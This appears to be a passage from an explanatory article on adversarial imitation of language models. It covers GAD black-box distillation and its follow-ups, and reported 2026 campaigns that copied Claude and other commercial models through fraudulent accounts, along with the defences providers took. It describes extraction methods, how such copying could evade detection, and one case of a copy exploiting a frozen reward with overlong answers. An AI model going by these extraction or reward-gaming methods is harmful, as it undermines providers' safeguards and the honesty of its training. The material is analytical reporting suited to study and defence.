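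The owner could test the suspect without access to its weights, by recording its actions and calculating how likely the original would have been to take each one. Suppose the original moves with probability 0.8 in a certain state, while separately trained policies move with probability 0.5. If the suspect moves on 40 of 50 visits, that result is about 15,000 times as likely under the original's probabilities as under the others'. A separately trained policy might happen to match the original in one state, but is much less likely to match it in hundreds.

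This comparison needs a good sample of separately trained policies, because on some tasks all competent policies act alike. It works best when there are several equally good ways to act, because agreement is then unlikely to come from competence alone. For a deterministic policy, repeated agreement in nearly identical states adds little evidence of copying, since the policy is effectively repeating one choice.

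A copier who can see the rewards can weaken the evidence of copying by training the copy further on them until its behaviour changes. The copy will then match the original less closely but may perform just as well, so comparing the two policies is more likely to expose someone who wanted the original's exact behaviour than someone who wanted a product to sell. Two policies may also behave alike because both developers started from the same public model, so an owner would need dated records of the original's training as well as the comparison.

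## Adversarial imitation of language models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its text can be treated as behaviour and copied like any other policy's. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning too, and since 2025 researchers have used a close relative of GAIL to train one model to write like another. AI companies have also accused competitors of copying their commercial models, but the public accounts describe collecting the models' answers and training on them, with no mention of a discriminator.

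### Text as a sequence of actions

The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the network's probability for each possible next token, and a rollout is a complete answer.

Copying a language model is easier than copying a robot's policy because the environment only appends the chosen token to the text. The copier needs only computing power to practise, not a simulator or the owner's cooperation. It can also give the target and the copy the same prompts, so the discriminator compares only their answers. Because the state contains everything written so far, the copy can represent a target that picks a side in its first sentence and sticks to it, whereas it could not represent the coin-flipping target in the two-state task.

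Customers of a commercial model have a form of query access because they choose the prompts, but they usually get back only text. Many providers also hide the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, so someone copying the model doesn't see some of its actions.

Tool use makes the outside environment matter again, because part of the text comes from the program the model runs, the website it searches or the customer it deals with. To practise such tasks, the copier needs the same program or website, or a good substitute, and rollouts are slow when a task has hundreds of steps.

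### Comparing two answers to the same prompt

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, presents the clearest adaptation of GAIL to text. Its method is called generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Distillation means training one model on another's outputs.

The discriminator starts as a duplicate of the copy with an extra output, which gives each complete answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Unlike the D of earlier sections, r can be any number. Training minimises

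L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_target) − r(x, y_copy) ) ]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the target's answer scores 2 points higher than the copy's, the loss is 0.13. If they score the same, it is 0.69, and if the copy's answer scores 2 points higher, it is 2.13. Only the difference matters, so the discriminator doesn't have to decide whether a prompt is easy or hard.

The copy's reward is the score its answer receives. As in GAIL, the gradient can't pass through the sampled actions, so the copy has to be trained with reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, eight here. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result serves as the advantage, so GRPO doesn't need a critic.

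Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that the ideal score is

r(x, y) = log [ p_target(y | x) / p_copy(y | x) ] + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Apart from that constant, this is the AIRL reward applied to whole answers, so a copy can again get away with leaving out some of what the target does. Ye and colleagues saw this in a toy experiment, where the target's outputs formed several clusters and the copy could represent only one. Supervised training spread the copy across all the outputs, while GAD concentrated it on a region it could reproduce well.

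### How well the copies scored

The target was GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots. The copies were five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each had one pass of supervised training on the answers, while the discriminator also trained, and then two adversarial passes. The baseline was ordinary supervised distillation, which is behavioural cloning for text.

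GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then marked that answer and the copy's out of 10. The reported score is the copy's mark as a percentage of the two marks combined, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. Near parity, one point on this scale is about a third of a mark. The table gives the scores before distillation, after supervised distillation and after GAD.

| Copy | Held-out prompts from the same source | Average of three other test sets |
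|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 / 47.5 / 48.9 | 46.0 / 46.2 / 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 / 49.2 / 50.8 | 48.3 / 48.3 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 / 50.6 / 52.1 | 49.5 / 49.1 / 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 / 47.6 / 48.1 | 46.6 / 47.4 / 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 / 49.7 / 50.3 | 47.6 / 48.4 / 49.5 |
| GPT-5-Chat (the target) | 51.7 | 49.8 |

GAD beat supervised distillation for every model on every test set, by an average of 1.1 points on the held-out prompts and 1.6 on the others. In almost all human comparisons, people preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other answer less than 30% of the time.

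Ye and colleagues describe the largest copy as comparable to GPT-5-Chat on this evaluation, but the evaluation barely separates strong models from weak ones. On the three other test sets, the 14B model was within 0.3 points of GPT-5-Chat before any distillation, and the 7B GAD copy scored higher than GPT-5-Chat. The prompts were general chat and instructions, so the scores don't measure how much of GPT-5-Chat's ability on hard problems the copies learned.

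The judge's scores also don't measure fidelity, and the evidence on that favours supervised training. The supervised 14B copy shared more word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD copy did, which Ye and colleagues interpret as overfitting to local patterns. On the held-out prompts, the supervised copy's answers averaged 319 tokens, close to the target's 329, while the GAD copy's averaged 439. The judge's instructions mention level of detail, so the extra length may have raised GAD's scores. A discriminator should easily detect answers that are a third too long, so the GAD copy probably still didn't closely match the target.

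Several variations gave worse results:

- With GAIL's own cross-entropy loss, the 3B copy scored 47.9 on the held-out prompts, only 0.4 above supervised distillation.
- Without early training for the discriminator, the 7B copy scored 49.0, slightly below supervised distillation. This fits the finding of Orsini and colleagues that an untrained discriminator spoils a cloned policy.
- A discriminator larger than the copy didn't help.
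- With a frozen discriminator, the copy began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

### Follow-ups and a simpler rival

Ma and colleagues retrained two of the same copies and used three other models as judges. Averaged over four test sets, GAD's lead over supervised distillation ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the copy and the judge. The advantage therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain.

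Their own change was to draw half of the discriminator's comparisons from the copy's answers over roughly the last 16 steps. This raised the average scores by another 1.0 to 2.0 points and made the discriminator's accuracy steadier. As with replay buffers in robotics, old answers can push even a perfect copy away from the target, but the bias is probably small when the answers are this recent.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies the step from scores to advantages as the main difficulty. One problem with that step follows from GRPO's formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. Suppose the target gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%. If the copy gives A 20% of the time, the ideal scores of A and B differ by 2.77. If it gives A 79% of the time, they differ by 0.06. After the division, groups with the same mix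 of answers have identical advantages in both cases. The updates therefore don't shrink as the copy approaches the target, and small errors in the scores matter more.

In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether the adversarial game is needed. They record the copy's answers once, before training, and pair each with the target's answer to the same prompt. After a short period of supervised training, they use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) to make the copy more likely to produce the target's answers and less likely to produce its own old ones. The method uses no discriminator, and the copy writes no new answers during training.

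The method matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set, by 0.9 points on average. For the 7B model, it took about 4 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with about 40 for GAD. The GAD scores came from Ye and colleagues' paper, not from a side-by-side run. Replacing the old answers with fresh ones partway through training lowered the scores, which counts against the theory that the copy needs up-to-date feedback. The method assumes that the target's answers are clearly better than the copy's, which *SODA* expects to fail for much larger copies.

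It also isn't designed for fidelity. Ma and colleagues' theorem applies to DPO's loss as well, and implies that a fully trained copy would have

p_copy ∝ p_start · (p_target / p_old)^(1/β)

where p_old produced the old answers, p_start is the copy after supervised training, and β is a setting that controls how far the copy may move. Suppose the copy starts at 50% for answer A, supervised training hasn't changed that, and the target gives A 80% of the time. With β = 1, the copy would end at 80%, but with β = 0.1, a common choice, it would give A practically every time. Real training stops well before that point, but the direction is towards exaggerating the target's preferences.

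### Learning reasoning from demonstrations

Other researchers use worked examples and adversarial training to teach language models to reason when no program can check the answers. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), one model learns to write answers like an expert's while a critic learns to tell them from the expert's. Reinforcement learning trains both to reason before they respond.

A critic can often tell two writers apart by style alone. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labelling all expert text as good and all of the learner's text as bad teaches the critic to recognise style instead of sound reasoning. The paper's method therefore also labels the learner's text as good when its final answer agrees with the expert's, and adds expert text with deliberate errors to the bad examples. GAD labels text only by its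 source, so some of its gains may be in style. That would matter less to someone who wants a faithful copy, since style is part of the target's behaviour.

### Reported copying of commercial models

Writers on AI policy use "adversarial distillation" in a different sense. When Just Security discusses the term, the adversary is a company that copies a model without permission, whatever training method it uses.

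In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had tried to copy their models this way. According to Lawfare, Google cited an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude models.

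A second report in September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven companies and gave much larger numbers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
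| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic gave no count for the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax. It said that SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors, and that MiniMax ran a service reselling access to American models through a shell company. It also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the exchanges for training.

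Much of the effort went into recovering Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic describes Alibaba turning this reasoning into examples for supervised training, and Xiaomi collecting data for both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The February report also describes DeepSeek using Claude as a reward model to grade answers. In GAD, the copier instead trains a separate discriminator and doesn't use the target as a judge.

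A provider might not be able to detect adversarial training. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* points out that GAD can reuse the target's answers during training, so its queries could look just like those for supervised distillation. GAD also needs relatively few queries. Ye and colleagues used 200,000 answers, not many more than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

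Anthropic found that Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct developers' working environments from recorded sessions, and that Alibaba used it to help build environments for reinforcement learning. A copy needs such environments to practise tool use, whatever the training method.

Anthropic bases its accusations on evidence such as network addresses, request metadata and shared payment methods, most of which outsiders can't check. It also competes with the accused companies and argues that the copying strengthens the case for export controls, which it supports. On September 8, three US agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, made similar accusations in a joint advisory. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

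China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory's claims groundless and described distillation as "a common practice", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP. In July, Moonshot had denied that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credited changes in architecture.

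Distillation itself is legal. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), found that the method has become mainstream in Chinese industry, with government encouragement. The dispute is over fake accounts, broken terms of use and possible theft of intellectual property. In July, Chinese officials told their US counterparts that they were open to acting on such theft, but made no concrete commitments.

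### Measures taken by November 2026

Anthropic blocks requests that its classifiers link to copying, bans accounts, and can require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity. It also shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes recorded outputs less useful for training.

The joint advisory recommends changing the answers given to suspected copiers. Providers can vary the style, limit the depth of reasoning, or switch to a weaker model without notice. Varying the style probably wouldn't stop GAD, which would learn to imitate the mixture of styles or part of it. A weaker model is a better defence because it gives the copier worse answers to imitate, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would also get those answers and wouldn't know why.

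The US government has mostly used warnings and chip controls. In April, the White House official Michael Kratsios issued a memo about the campaigns, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and trade blacklisting were possible. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The rule limits the computing available for training, including the practice that methods like GAD require, but it doesn't regulate distillation.

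The safeguards seem to be having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says they have helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model and have slowed Moonshot. One source said Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become harder to get. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (2026), expects the safeguards to affect some Chinese companies sooner than the chip rule. Companies use distilled answers mainly to refine existing models, while the chip rule limits the much larger training runs behind new ones.
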